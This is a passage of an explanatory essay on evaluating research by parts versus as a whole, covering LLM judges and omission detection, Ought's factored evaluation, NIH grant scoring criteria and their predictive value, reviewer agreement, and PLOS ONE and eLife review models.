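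Language models make the same mistake. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave models a full reference answer to a question and a second answer that covered only half of the reference. When the models split the second answer into claims and checked each against the reference, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 55.5%. When they instead split the reference into claims and checked whether the second answer contained each one, the rates were 87% and 95%. Just telling a model to consider completeness didn't close the gap.

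So judges can find omissions if they have a list of what should be there. Such lists exist for some questions of validity, for example lists of what a clinical trial report must contain. Nobody has a complete list for significance. In the wells example, none of the programme officer's six questions covered the law on certificates, and splitting them further wouldn't have produced one that did.

Another kind of error came from context that was too spread out to quote. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. If *q* is the quotation and *t* is the full review, many of the false claims followed the same pattern:

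P(claim | *q*) > 0.6, but P(claim | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely to someone who has read only the quotation, even though the full review makes it very unlikely. Quotations were limited to about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have corrected the impression, but in other cases the relevant details were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Finally, a paragraph can convey something that none of its sentences states. One review describes a woman called Ruth who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph makes the film sound good, although no single sentence is much evidence of its quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve failures on true claims.

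Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found a similar division when they planted errors in the work of AI research agents and asked language models to score the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4 scored the original report higher in 38% of cases when it read whole reports and in 55% when it read them in pieces. Ties counted as failures, so guessing wouldn't score 50%. Reading in pieces was better for finding local errors such as omitted evidence, partly because the model was given the altered passage directly, while reading the whole report was better for noticing that it had drifted off topic or that an agent had reflected only superficially on its findings.

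### Which errors would deeper trees cure?

Ought proposed using larger trees and letting rebuttals make claims of their own. This should work for the example about the activists, where the second expert could claim that the characters are adults and support this with several quotations, including one that mentions a college graduate. It should also help with the film banned in China. The second expert could say that no sub-claim connects the reviewer's excitement to the politics, and a judge could confirm this by reading four sentences. Judges could even check that a whole review never mentions a point. Twenty-five of them could each read 200 characters and report whether their piece mentions it.

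Ruth's case is harder. Experts could write a sub-claim for each incident, and judges might agree that each one makes Ruth sympathetic. But a sympathetic character isn't enough to make a film good, so someone still has to judge what the incidents together imply about the film. Adding more levels of sub-claims moves that judgement to the top of the tree without making it easier. This is the sort of unsplittable part that worried Wentworth.

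A deeper tree also has more steps that can fail. With the best-fit settings at depth 2, 42% of true claims passed, and trees had an average of 4.2 steps. If steps pass or fail independently, each step *p* in a true claim's tree must have passed with a probability given by

*p*^4.2 = 0.42, so *p* ≈ 0.81.

Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually be reliable. At depth 2, experts divided each claim into 3.2 parts on average. If they kept doing so, a depth-5 tree would have 1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ ≈ 152 steps. With *p* at 0.81, practically no true claim would pass. To keep recall at 42%, *p* would have to rise to about 0.994. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier to raise *p* that far.

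Judges who see only part of an argument make this worse, because they may distrust a step when they can't see what supports it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes language models that check the commands AI agents send to other software. The models score each value in a command, and the command's overall score can't exceed the lowest of those scores. In correct commands on one benchmark, the lowest score fell more often than chance would predict on a value whose source was out of view.

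Ought had already tried limiting the number of steps by having the two experts agree to follow only one branch of the tree. A depth-5 tree would then need about five judgements instead of 152. But this relies on the opposing expert to find the flawed branch, so the judges can safely skip the other branches only if an able critic has examined them.

Ought never ran the deeper trees. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* reports that Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments in late 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. In a later comment on Owain Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai said that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he could find no follow-up, and asked what had happened.

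The closest later experiment with people is Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They asked 32 graduates to answer exam questions, then had others compare two answers and give their own verdict, others compare two of those verdicts, and so on. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels. In English it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. Much of this gain came from using more people, since letting enough lower-level judges vote to match the total effort gave up to 91% in mathematics and 63% in English. Each subject also had only 64 questions, so the last level gained two correct answers in mathematics and four in English. When AI models wrote the answers and earlier critiques, the third level of criticism did slightly worse than the second in both mathematics tests and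 in an English test. Unlike Ought's judges, these participants could read all the earlier work, so the experiment tests repeated checking but not whether people can judge well when they see only part of the work.

Experiments with language models have tested depth more directly. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had models write one argument for a claim and one against it. At depth 2, the models also wrote one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The models scored the arguments, and a formula combined the scores. When the claim started with a neutral score, so that only the arguments counted, depth 2 raised accuracy in 15 of 22 comparisons, by at most four percentage points. When the claim started with the model's own estimate of its truth, depth 2 raised accuracy in only 4 comparisons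 and lowered it in 12. The neutral start is more like Ought's experiment, because Ought's judges had no opinion of their own about the claim.

The rule for combining arguments can matter more than the depth of the argument tree. In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the strength of each argument by having a model compare it directly with its opponents. With one argument on each side, going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered accuracy for all five models on all three sets of claims, by about 13 points on average. When they scored trees of the same shape with Freedman and colleagues' method, the second level instead raised accuracy by about one point. The models in both studies are much weaker than today's, so a stronger judge might make better use of the extra arguments.

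Splitting criteria has worked better when researchers also removed bad ones. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write criteria for comparing two answers and to divide any criterion that too many sample answers satisfied, which raised the average number of criteria from about 7 to 20. They discarded duplicates and any criterion that favoured a weaker model's answer over a stronger model's, and gave less weight to criteria that overlapped. GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding rose from 55.6% without criteria to 73.3%. It fell to 42.9% with a simple list of criteria written without sample answers. Filtering out criteria that favour the weaker model works because people can usually tell which of two models is stronger. An overseer judging research would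 need a similar way to tell which work is better, and the obvious substitute, the researchers' reputations, would favour people who are already well known.

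## Grant review at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also judges research in parts, but its judges are experts who can read the whole proposal. It awards more than 80% of its $47.5 billion budget as grants, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). Since 2009, its reviewers have scored the parts of each proposal and then, separately, the whole. Researchers can use hundreds of thousands of these scores to study how experts get from the part scores to the overall score, and whether the overall score predicts anything.

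### Five scores and a sixth

Each proposal goes to a *study section*, a panel of mostly non-government scientists. At least three members write critiques and give scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Until 2025 they scored five criteria: *significance* (the importance of the problem), *innovation* (the novelty of the ideas or methods), *approach* (the design of the study), *investigators* (the applicants' expertise) and *environment* (their institution's resources).

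The same reviewers also give an *overall impact score* for how likely the project is to have "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. The panel normally discusses the better half of the proposals, then every member votes. NIH averages the votes and multiplies by ten, so final scores run from 10 to 90. For many grants it also calculates a percentile, which ranks the proposal against others that the same panel has reviewed. Lower numbers are better on all these scales.

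In its answers to common questions, NIH explains that a significance score largely assumes the project will succeed, while the overall impact score does not. So a proposal to cure a common disease with a hopeless experiment could get a good score for significance and a bad one for overall impact. Work on a major disease isn't automatically significant, because the specific problem may matter little to patients or the study may repeat published work.

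NIH also tells reviewers that "there is no formula to derive the overall impact score" from the criterion scores. Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes, gave two reasons in the institute's *More on Criterion Scores* (2010). First, the right weights depend on the project. A shared database for other researchers may need no innovation, and too much could even be undesirable. Second, the panel's discussion changes the overall score, while the criterion scores stay as the reviewers first gave them. Berg's first reason is Kuhn's weighting problem, but here the weights vary between proposals as well as between judges.

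### How panels weigh the parts in practice

In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) examined how much weight panels give each criterion in practice. They had criterion scores for 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013 for R01 grants, NIH's main grant for research projects. For the 71,651 applications that panels discussed, they fitted a formula that predicts the overall score from the five criterion scores.

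| Criterion | Change in overall score (10 to 90) per point | Correlation with overall score | Width of the middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 7.6 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Significance | 3.4 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| Innovation | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| Investigators | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | −0.2 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

If two proposals differed only by one point on approach, their overall scores differed by 7.6 points on average. For one point on significance, the difference was less than half as large. Approach also had the strongest link with funding. A one-point improvement in approach multiplied the odds of getting a grant by 6.2, compared with 2.1 for significance. In Berg's earlier sample of 360 applications, approach alone had a correlation of 0.74 with the overall score, and the best weighting of all five criteria raised this only to 0.78.

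Eblen and colleagues' simple formula accounts for 75% of the variation in overall scores, even though no formula is supposed to produce the overall score. The remaining quarter could reflect expert insight into particular proposals, or the kind of inconsistency that makes people worse than formulas at predicting job performance. Eblen and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they compared the scores with funding decisions and not with what the projects later achieved.

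They also found that proposals with good scores for both approach and significance did better than the separate effects of the two scores would predict. By the same calculation, proposals with one good score and one bad score did worse. Panels therefore already penalised lopsided proposals to some extent.

Reviewers may give approach so much weight because it is the part they can check. A statistician can show the rest of the panel that a study has too few patients, but a reviewer who finds the topic unexciting has much less to point to. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, said at an NIH webinar in August 2026 that a young scientist with an interesting idea may get a weaker methods score because the approach is very new, and that this can pull down the overall score even if everything else looks strong.

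But approach scores also vary more than scores on the other criteria. Most applicants presumably choose a problem that their field considers important, so panels have less basis for separating them on significance. The wider variation in approach scores helps explain why they have the highest correlation with the overall score, but it doesn't directly explain why each point of approach counts for more. If the two criteria mattered equally and reviewers used a narrower range for significance, a point of significance should count for more than a point of approach.

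This explanation could still hold if the scores contain random error. When scores fall within a narrow range, error makes up more of the differences between them, so a fitted formula underestimates their importance. Because approach and significance are closely correlated (0.72), the formula would attribute some of the effect of significance to approach. Reviewers might also decide how much they like a proposal and then choose the criterion scores to match. Approach should have a large weight anyway, since a badly designed study is unlikely to influence its field, however important its subject. The coefficients are what one would expect if reviewers rely on what they can check, but they don't prove it.

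### A limit set by importance

NIH changed the criteria for applications due from 25 January 2025. NIH (2023) explained that researchers had long complained about the complexity of the process, and that it was also concerned about the influence of reputations. The new framework has three factors:

- *Importance of the research* combines significance and innovation. Reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
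- *Rigour and feasibility* replaces approach, also with a score from 1 to 9.
- *Expertise and resources* replaces investigators and environment. Reviewers only state whether these are appropriate for the project, and must explain any gap.

The check on expertise probably discards little information. Most applicants in Eblen and colleagues' data had excellent scores for investigators and environment, and those scores had little effect once the other scores were taken into account. The check also gives reviewers less opportunity to reward a famous name.

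Reviewers still give an overall impact score, but a guide NIH released in March 2025 tells them it can't be better than the importance score. Problems with rigour or expertise can make the overall score worse, but strengths there can't make up for low importance, on the reasoning that good methods don't make an unimportant question important. The guide also tells reviewers not to average the importance and rigour scores. Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, a talk at Florida State University, gave applicants the same rule about the limit on the overall score.

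Suppose a reviewer scores two proposals. Proposal A would use impeccable methods to repeat a well-understood blood measurement in one more group of patients. Proposal B would test a new explanation for kidney failure, but recruiting enough patients may be difficult.

| | Importance | Rigour and feasibility | Average | Best overall score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
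| Proposal B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |

A wins if the scores are averaged. Under the cap, A can't do better than 5, while B starts at 2 and may get a worse score because of its weak plan. If the reviewer adds two points, B gets a 4 and wins, but if the reviewer adds four, B gets a 6 and loses. NIH's guide leaves the size of this adjustment to the reviewer, so the cap only partly determines how the scores are combined.

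The old panels would probably have preferred A. If importance counts as significance and rigour as approach, Eblen and colleagues' coefficients give A an advantage of 4 × 7.6 = 30.4 points for approach and a disadvantage of 3 × 3.4 = 10.2 points for significance. A is therefore about 20 points ahead on the scale from 10 to 90, or somewhat less after a penalty for being lopsided.

The limit isn't entirely new. Under a 2013 chart in NIH's *Additional Scoring Guidance for Research Applications*, a proposal on a moderately important problem was already supposed to get a medium score, even if it had no weaknesses. Yet approach dominated the scores that Eblen and colleagues studied, though panels gave most of those scores before the chart came out. The newer instructions are much more explicit. NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, a one-page summary for panel meetings, calls importance "the primary driver of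 overall impact".

If reviewers follow these instructions, the final score will depend more on importance, which is harder to check than approach. When a reviewer wrongly gives an important project a 5, excellent methods can no longer compensate for the mistake. NIH planned to collect feedback and analyse data on the framework, according to ScienceBlog's *NIH revises grant review process to improve focus on scientific merit*. NIH doesn't seem to have published an analysis of the new scores, so it is unclear whether importance now affects the final score more than approach does.

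### Do better scores lead to more influential research?

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tested whether panels can predict how influential a project will be. For 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008, they counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. They looked only at funded projects, because a grant itself helps people publish.

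Grants with a percentile score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) had 19% fewer citations. Some of this gap could reflect the applicants' past success, which a funder could see on a CV. Li and Agha therefore compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier papers and citations, experience, previous grants, institution and other characteristics. The gap in citations was still 15%, which suggests that panels know something about a proposal that isn't in the applicant's record.

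Panels were better at identifying future successes than future failures. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year and 14% fewer patents. The relationship was steepest among the best scores. After the adjustments, better scores were not associated with fewer rarely cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now funds few proposals with worse scores. Among these, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better did noticeably better than the rest, but from the 3rd to the 20th the scores were little help in predicting productivity. Even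 among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

Fang and colleagues also split the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. If one picks a grant at random from each half, the more-cited grant has the better percentile 54% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a kind of pairwise accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The narrower range explains part of the contrast with Li and Agha, who included grants with percentiles beyond 40, because a 5 is easier to distinguish from a 45 than from a 15. But the main reason is that Li and Agha measure the difference between averages, while Fang and colleagues measure how well the score predicts the result of a single grant.

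Li and Agha's figures show that the average difference is a poor guide to a single grant. The mean number of citations per grant was 291, so a difference of 19% is about 54 citations. The standard deviation was 574, more than ten times as large. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.09, and squaring that means the scores account for just under 1% of the variation in citations. This rough calculation suggests that the scores predict individual results poorly over the whole range too.

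A difference of 15% is valuable to an agency that awards thousands of grants, because luck in individual projects largely averages out. But for an applicant who misses the cut-off by three percentile points, the decision is close to a lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of proposals, and NIH could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

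Nora Volkow, who directs NIH's institute on drug abuse, told the August webinar that the institute once used extra stimulus money to fund proposals just beyond its usual cut-off. It later compared them with grants it had funded in the normal way and found no difference. One would expect this even if panels had some skill, since proposals on either side of a cut-off have similar scores.

Fang and colleagues also give reasons the correlation might exaggerate that skill. Over the decades, papers collected more citations while funding cut-offs became stricter, which alone would link better scores to more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. But grants that NIH funds despite a poor score often receive reduced budgets, which could lower their output.

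This evidence doesn't show whether reviewers are good at judging importance in particular. Both papers use scores for whole proposals, and NIH introduced criterion scores only after the last of these grants. The panels' small advantage could have come entirely from recognizing which experiments would work. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. A useful next step would be to compare the newer criterion scores with later citations and test whether a simple formula based on those scores predicts citations better than the panel's overall score does.

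### Would another panel agree?

If reviewers disagree about the same proposal, its score depends partly on who read it. Researchers often measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. A value of 1 means all the variation comes from the proposals, and many researchers regard 0.75 as good.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, report that single reviewers in earlier studies fell far short of this. The figure was between 0.17 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers helps. If *r* is the figure for one reviewer, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

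*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.26, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.51, and a funder needs nine reviewers to pass 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that, for the range of values in these studies, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per proposal.

An NIH panel has more than three voters, but their votes aren't independent. Most members learn about the proposal mainly from the three assigned reviewers, whose final scores set a range for everyone else. Members must give a reason for voting outside this range. The extra votes therefore remove less error than the formula predicts.

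Hesselberg and colleagues' own data covered 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Very little of the disagreement came from reviewers being consistently harsh or generous, which a funder could correct for. Most of it was specific to the proposal or had no identifiable source. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little. Three of the four funders have used the same three criteria (excellence, impact and implementation) since 2019.

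Reviewers seem to agree more about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund for 81% to 82% of the weaker proposals, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Some of that gap is due to chance, since two reviewers will often agree on "no" if reviewers give few proposals a fundable score. Their scores differed more, on average, for the weaker proposals, but a disagreement between "fair" and "deficient" doesn't affect the decision.

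Reviewer agreement isn't always low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement for a European Union funding scheme, even before the reviewers met to discuss the proposals.

Disagreement between reviewers can't fully explain why NIH scores predict so little. Random error lowers a score's correlation with any other measure, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability. If reliability is 0.51, removing all the disagreement would raise a correlation of 0.09 to about 0.13. Reliability is probably lower among funded proposals because their scores are so similar. But even if it were only 0.1, the correlation would rise to about 0.28, and the score would explain about 8% of the variation in citations. Much of the rest must come from things reviewers couldn't know, or from the way citations accumulate.

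### Scores now decide less

About half of NIH's institutes used to set a *payline*, a cut-off score or percentile, and fund nearly every application that met it. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and to consider the full reviews, along with health priorities, career stage, geography and available money. Institute directors still make the final decision.

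One argument for the change is that an average hides disagreement. At the August webinar, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, Jon Lorsch, compared a proposal that gets three scores of 3 with one that gets a 1, a 3 and a 6. After discussion, both proposals might receive a final score of 30. A programme officer who reads the critiques can see that reviewers disagreed about the second proposal and ask why.

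In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), NIH proposed going further by keeping overall scores and percentiles secret, even from its own programme staff. Staff would learn only whether a proposal was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. One reason NIH gave was that scores discriminate imperfectly between proposals. Staff would still receive the critiques and the assigned reviewers' separate scores for importance and rigour, but they would have to combine them without knowing how highly the panel had rated the proposal within its category.

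Fang and colleagues' results support using broad categories, but the top category would hold nearly twice as many proposals as NIH could fund at its 2025 success rate. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a biomedical researcher who sits on NIH panels, puts the overall rate at about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%. The top category would also hide the distinction that panels make best, between the top two or three percent of proposals and the rest.

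DrugMonkey suspects that NIH already chose its 2026 grants in much this way. The percentile at which funding was almost certain had fallen from about the 9th to the 4th, and many proposals with single-digit percentiles received nothing. Most panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications because NIH is receiving record numbers of them, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The middle third remains eligible for funding without discussion. In Eblen and colleagues' data, NIH funded only one of the 52,056 applications that panels had not discussed.

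Programme staff don't make the final decision either. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR that a further stage of review had become a "black hole". Awards that Troyer had signed came back after the health department, the White House or its budget office flagged them as unacceptable. If NIH also stops releasing overall scores, applicants and the public will find it harder to tell whether a proposal failed on its scientific merit.

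## Journals that separate soundness from importance

NIH panels give the most weight to the part of a proposal that they can check. Some journals have gone further and stopped asking referees about importance. The best known is PLOS ONE, which the non-profit Public Library of Science (PLOS) launched in 2006 for research in every field of science and medicine. Its referees judge only whether a paper is sound, leaving readers to decide after publication whether it matters. Its record therefore provides twenty years of evidence about the effects of reviewing for validity alone.

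### What PLOS ONE's founders expected

*The Scholarly Kitchen* (2010), a blog about academic publishing, quotes an early statement from PLOS ONE complaining that editors' ideas of what is interesting are subjective, frustrate authors and delay publication. Chris Surridge, the journal's first managing editor, preferred a more objective question: "Is this properly done science". Readers would judge importance after publication because, according to PLOS ONE's *Journal Information*, they know best what interests them. PLOS gave them tools to comment on and rate papers.

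PLOS One's *Criteria for Publication* still leaves out importance. It requires original research, high technical standards, conclusions that the data support, clear English, ethical conduct and proper reporting. The journal welcomes null results (studies that find no effect). But authors who repeat earlier work must give a sound scientific reason, or the journal will probably reject the paper. Editors therefore still make a small judgment about significance when they decide whether the repetition was worthwhile.

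Peer review still takes a lot of work when reviewers don't have to judge importance. Journalology's *Peer review lite at PLoS ONE* (2007), a post by someone involved with a group of journals that had a similar policy, pointed out that it usually takes at least two experts to judge a paper's topic, methods and statistics.

### What happened to the journal

PLOS ONE soon became the largest journal in the world. It published 31,509 papers in 2013, about 86 a day, and 28,107 in 2015, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *PLOS ONE Shrinks by 11 Percent* (2016). By 2025 the number had fallen to 11,952, according to the citation database Exaly. One possible cause is a decline in the journal's *impact factor*, the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. Physics Today's *Large drop in submissions at world’s largest open access journal* (2014) reports that the researcher Phil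 Davis partly blamed the drop on a decline in the impact factor in June 2013. Many scientific societies had also started similar journals.

A PLOS ONE editor told Toledo that the journal accepted about 70% of submissions in 2012 (*Changing scientific communication*). Manusights' *PLOS ONE acceptance rate* puts the rate at 49.9% for early 2021 and 26% for 2025, and attributes the fall to a larger and more varied pool of submissions, not to higher standards. But if the journal still accepted 70% in 2013, it received about 45,000 manuscripts that year, and dividing its 2025 output by 26% gives about 46,000. So it seems to have received about as many manuscripts in 2025 as in 2013 but published little more than a third as many. Either the submissions got much worse or the editors now apply similar written criteria more strictly.

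Papers selected only for soundness have still attracted a respectable number of citations on average. *PLoS ONE* averaged 4.37 citations per paper in 2010 and 3.12 in 2024, according to Journal Indicators. Its score adjusted for citation rates in each field has been slightly above 1, or roughly average, every year since 2008.

The citations are very unevenly spread, however. Exaly lists about 314,000 documents with 9.6 million citations, or 31 each on average, but 472 of them have at least 472 citations each, more than fifteen times the average. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and citations are uneven at selective journals too. Still, a reader who knows only that all these papers passed the same check cannot pick out the one in 670 that is cited this often.

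Readers did judge importance by choosing which papers to cite, but many people still go by the journal. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich, told The Scientist (*AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*) that researchers need "some proxies for quality" because so much work appears every day, and that many use the journal's name. If Davis was right about the impact factor, authors who stopped submitting to PLOS ONE were responding to a similar proxy. Editors have also resumed a small part of this judging. In PLOS's *Editors' picks* (2025), staff editors selected a few standout papers from the year.

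### Referees disagree about soundness too

If validity is the objective part of peer review, referees who judge only validity should agree more than referees who also judge importance. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined PLOS ONE's confidential files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012, including 24,022 reviews. They scored each referee's recommendation as 1 for reject, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision or 4 for accept.

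Agreement among PLOS ONE's referees was only 0.19 in the first round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it hardly improved in the next two rounds. Teplitskiy and colleagues compare this with an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of journal peer review. On another measure, the intraclass correlation, which the Norwegian grant studies also used, those 48 studies averaged 0.34, while PLOS ONE's figure was still 0.19. Its referees therefore agreed about as much as other referees on one measure and less on the other. The researchers had added random noise to the data to protect privacy, but too little to explain such low agreement.

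They also tested whether referees favour people they are close to. A referee who had written a paper with one of the authors was at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone further away was at distance 3. Among referees of the same manuscript, each step closer raised the score by about 0.11 points. The researchers estimate that referees recommend rejection 7% of the time at distance 1 and 20% of the time at distance 3.

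Favouritism towards friends or shared tastes about what is interesting could explain this, but Teplitskiy and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that scientists belong to *schools of thought* with different views about which methods and assumptions are valid. Referees at distance 2 have little to gain from helping the authors, yet they scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than referees at distance 3 did. The journal also has room for every sound paper, so referees have less reason to help friends or block rivals. Neuroscientists also disagree about basic matters, such as how far findings in mice apply to people, so two of them could accept every measurement in a mouse experiment and still disagree about whether it supports a conclusion about the human brain.

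The evidence that schools of thought influence referees is suggestive, but they seem to explain little of the disagreement. Closeness and the referees' prominence together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript. Co-authorship may be a crude measure of a school, since people can share assumptions without working together. Referees may also have ignored their instructions and judged importance. But Teplitskiy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers scored methods and significance separately and agreed no more about methods than about significance.

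This weakens the claim that validity can be checked and significance can't. In the wells example, a reviewer from any school can check whether a cited paper exists or whether the code reproduces the table. But two competent statisticians could give the officer different answers to question 6, because one might insist on choosing the trial wells at random while the other accepts a sample from known trouble spots.

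Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, replace the two categories of soundness and importance with three. They took ten criteria from reviewer guidelines, mostly those of computer science conferences, and asked how reliably anyone could establish the right answer at the time of the decision. They think this can be done relatively reliably only for completeness of reporting. They rate the ability to establish the answer as "limited" for soundness, methods and reproducibility, and "unavailable" for novelty and significance. Novelty arguably belongs in the middle group, because it is a fact about the existing literature. Under either classification, an overseer who accepts only answers that can be checked reliably will learn whether a paper's reporting is complete, but not whether the paper is valid.

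### eLife's two verdicts

The biology journal eLife asks its referees about both soundness and importance and publishes the answers separately. Since 2023 it has published every paper its editors send to referees, along with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment normally uses one term that eLife has defined for the significance of the findings and another for the strength of the evidence.

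In *The eLife Model*, Adamson counted how often editors and referees used the terms for the first versions of 2,051 papers. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) tested how readers understand the terms by asking 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, to rate imaginary studies from 0 to 100 based on a single term. The table combines both sets of results.

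| Scale | Term | Meaning, in brief | Share of papers | Readers' median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Landmark | Profound implications, widespread influence | At most 7% with "fundamental" | 94 |
| | Fundamental | Substantial advance on a major question | At most 7% with "landmark" | 83 |
| | Important | Implications beyond one subfield | 42% | 72 |
| | Valuable | Implications for one subfield | 37% | 70 |
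| | Useful | Focused importance and scope | 14% | 60 |
| Strength | Exceptional | Sets a new standard for the field | One paper | 95 |
| | Compelling | More rigorous than current best practice | 13% | 80 |
| | Convincing | In line with current best practice | 27% | 75 |
| | Solid | Only minor weaknesses | 35% | 74 |
| | Incomplete | Supports the main claims only partly | 23% | 20 |
| | Inadequate | Doesn't support the main claims | 2% | 10 |

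A paper can do well on one scale and badly on the other. In one of eLife's invented examples, researchers discover a new way for cells to move. The assessment calls the discovery fundamental and some of the imaging compelling, but the functional analyses inadequate, because they rely on very few drugs. An average would make this paper look mediocre. With separate verdicts, a biologist looking for something to test can see that the discovery is worth following up, and a doctor can see that it is too early to rely on it.

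But the terms don't convey these verdicts clearly. Only 20% of Hardwicke and colleagues' participants put the significance terms in the intended order, and only 15% did so for the strength terms. When the researchers used plain phrases, such as "high importance" and "weak support", the figures rose to 62% and 67%. Nearly four in five eLife papers are either "important" or "valuable", yet participants rated these terms only two points apart. The participants saw neither the definitions nor the order of the terms, so these results show a problem with the wording and are little evidence about the referees' judgement.

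The published terms can't show how much referees agree either, because the editor and referees write each assessment together. After authors revised their papers, the final rating for strength had improved for 44% of papers, while the rating for significance had stayed the same for 76%. Adamson's explanation is that new experiments can strengthen a claim, but a paper's implications depend mostly on the question the authors chose at the start. If so, much of a paper's significance depends on research taste. The 44% may be too high, because Adamson left out 516 papers whose authors hadn't declared a final version, perhaps including some with problems they couldn't fix.

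eLife's editors also make a judgement before referees see the paper. According to *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review*, they consider whether they can find good referees and whether the reviews would be valuable to other scientists. In 2025 they sent 35% of submissions for review. This probably removes many papers of little interest, which may be why the significance scale has no term for an unimportant paper.

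### The dispute over eLife's impact factor

In October 2024, Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, stopped adding eLife's new papers to Web of Science, its database of research papers. Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) reports that Clarivate objected to including papers that eLife itself called incomplete or inadequate, but offered to include the rest. eLife agreed to supply only final versions with evidence rated "solid" or better, about 93% of them. A journal that Web of Science covers only in part can't have an impact factor, so eLife lost its own.

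Clarivate turned the six-point scale for evidence into a pass or fail and ignored the scale for significance. It therefore includes a paper rated "useful" with "solid" evidence but excludes a "landmark" paper with "incomplete" evidence. PLOS ONE has much the same rule.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Disruption as an End in Itself* (2024) notes that Web of Science has long given full coverage only to journals that reject papers that fail peer review. DORA (2024), a campaign against judging research by journal metrics, replies that papers rejected by one journal tend to appear in another, often unchanged, and that databases then include them anyway. DORA's argument is the better one for readers, because a weak paper in eLife carries a warning, while the same paper in another journal may look as though it passed peer review.

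Many authors stopped submitting to eLife because it lost its impact factor. Rodgers and Pattinson, who both work for eLife, report that submissions fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025, with a drop of 18% in the UK and 80% in China. Yet over 95% of the institutions and funders that answered eLife's survey had said they would still consider its papers when evaluating researchers. Many researchers told eLife that their institutions were not yet following official policy in their evaluations. The mix of significance ratings barely changed, so authors were avoiding eLife even though its referees rated its papers about as highly as before.

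### Who should judge importance, and when?

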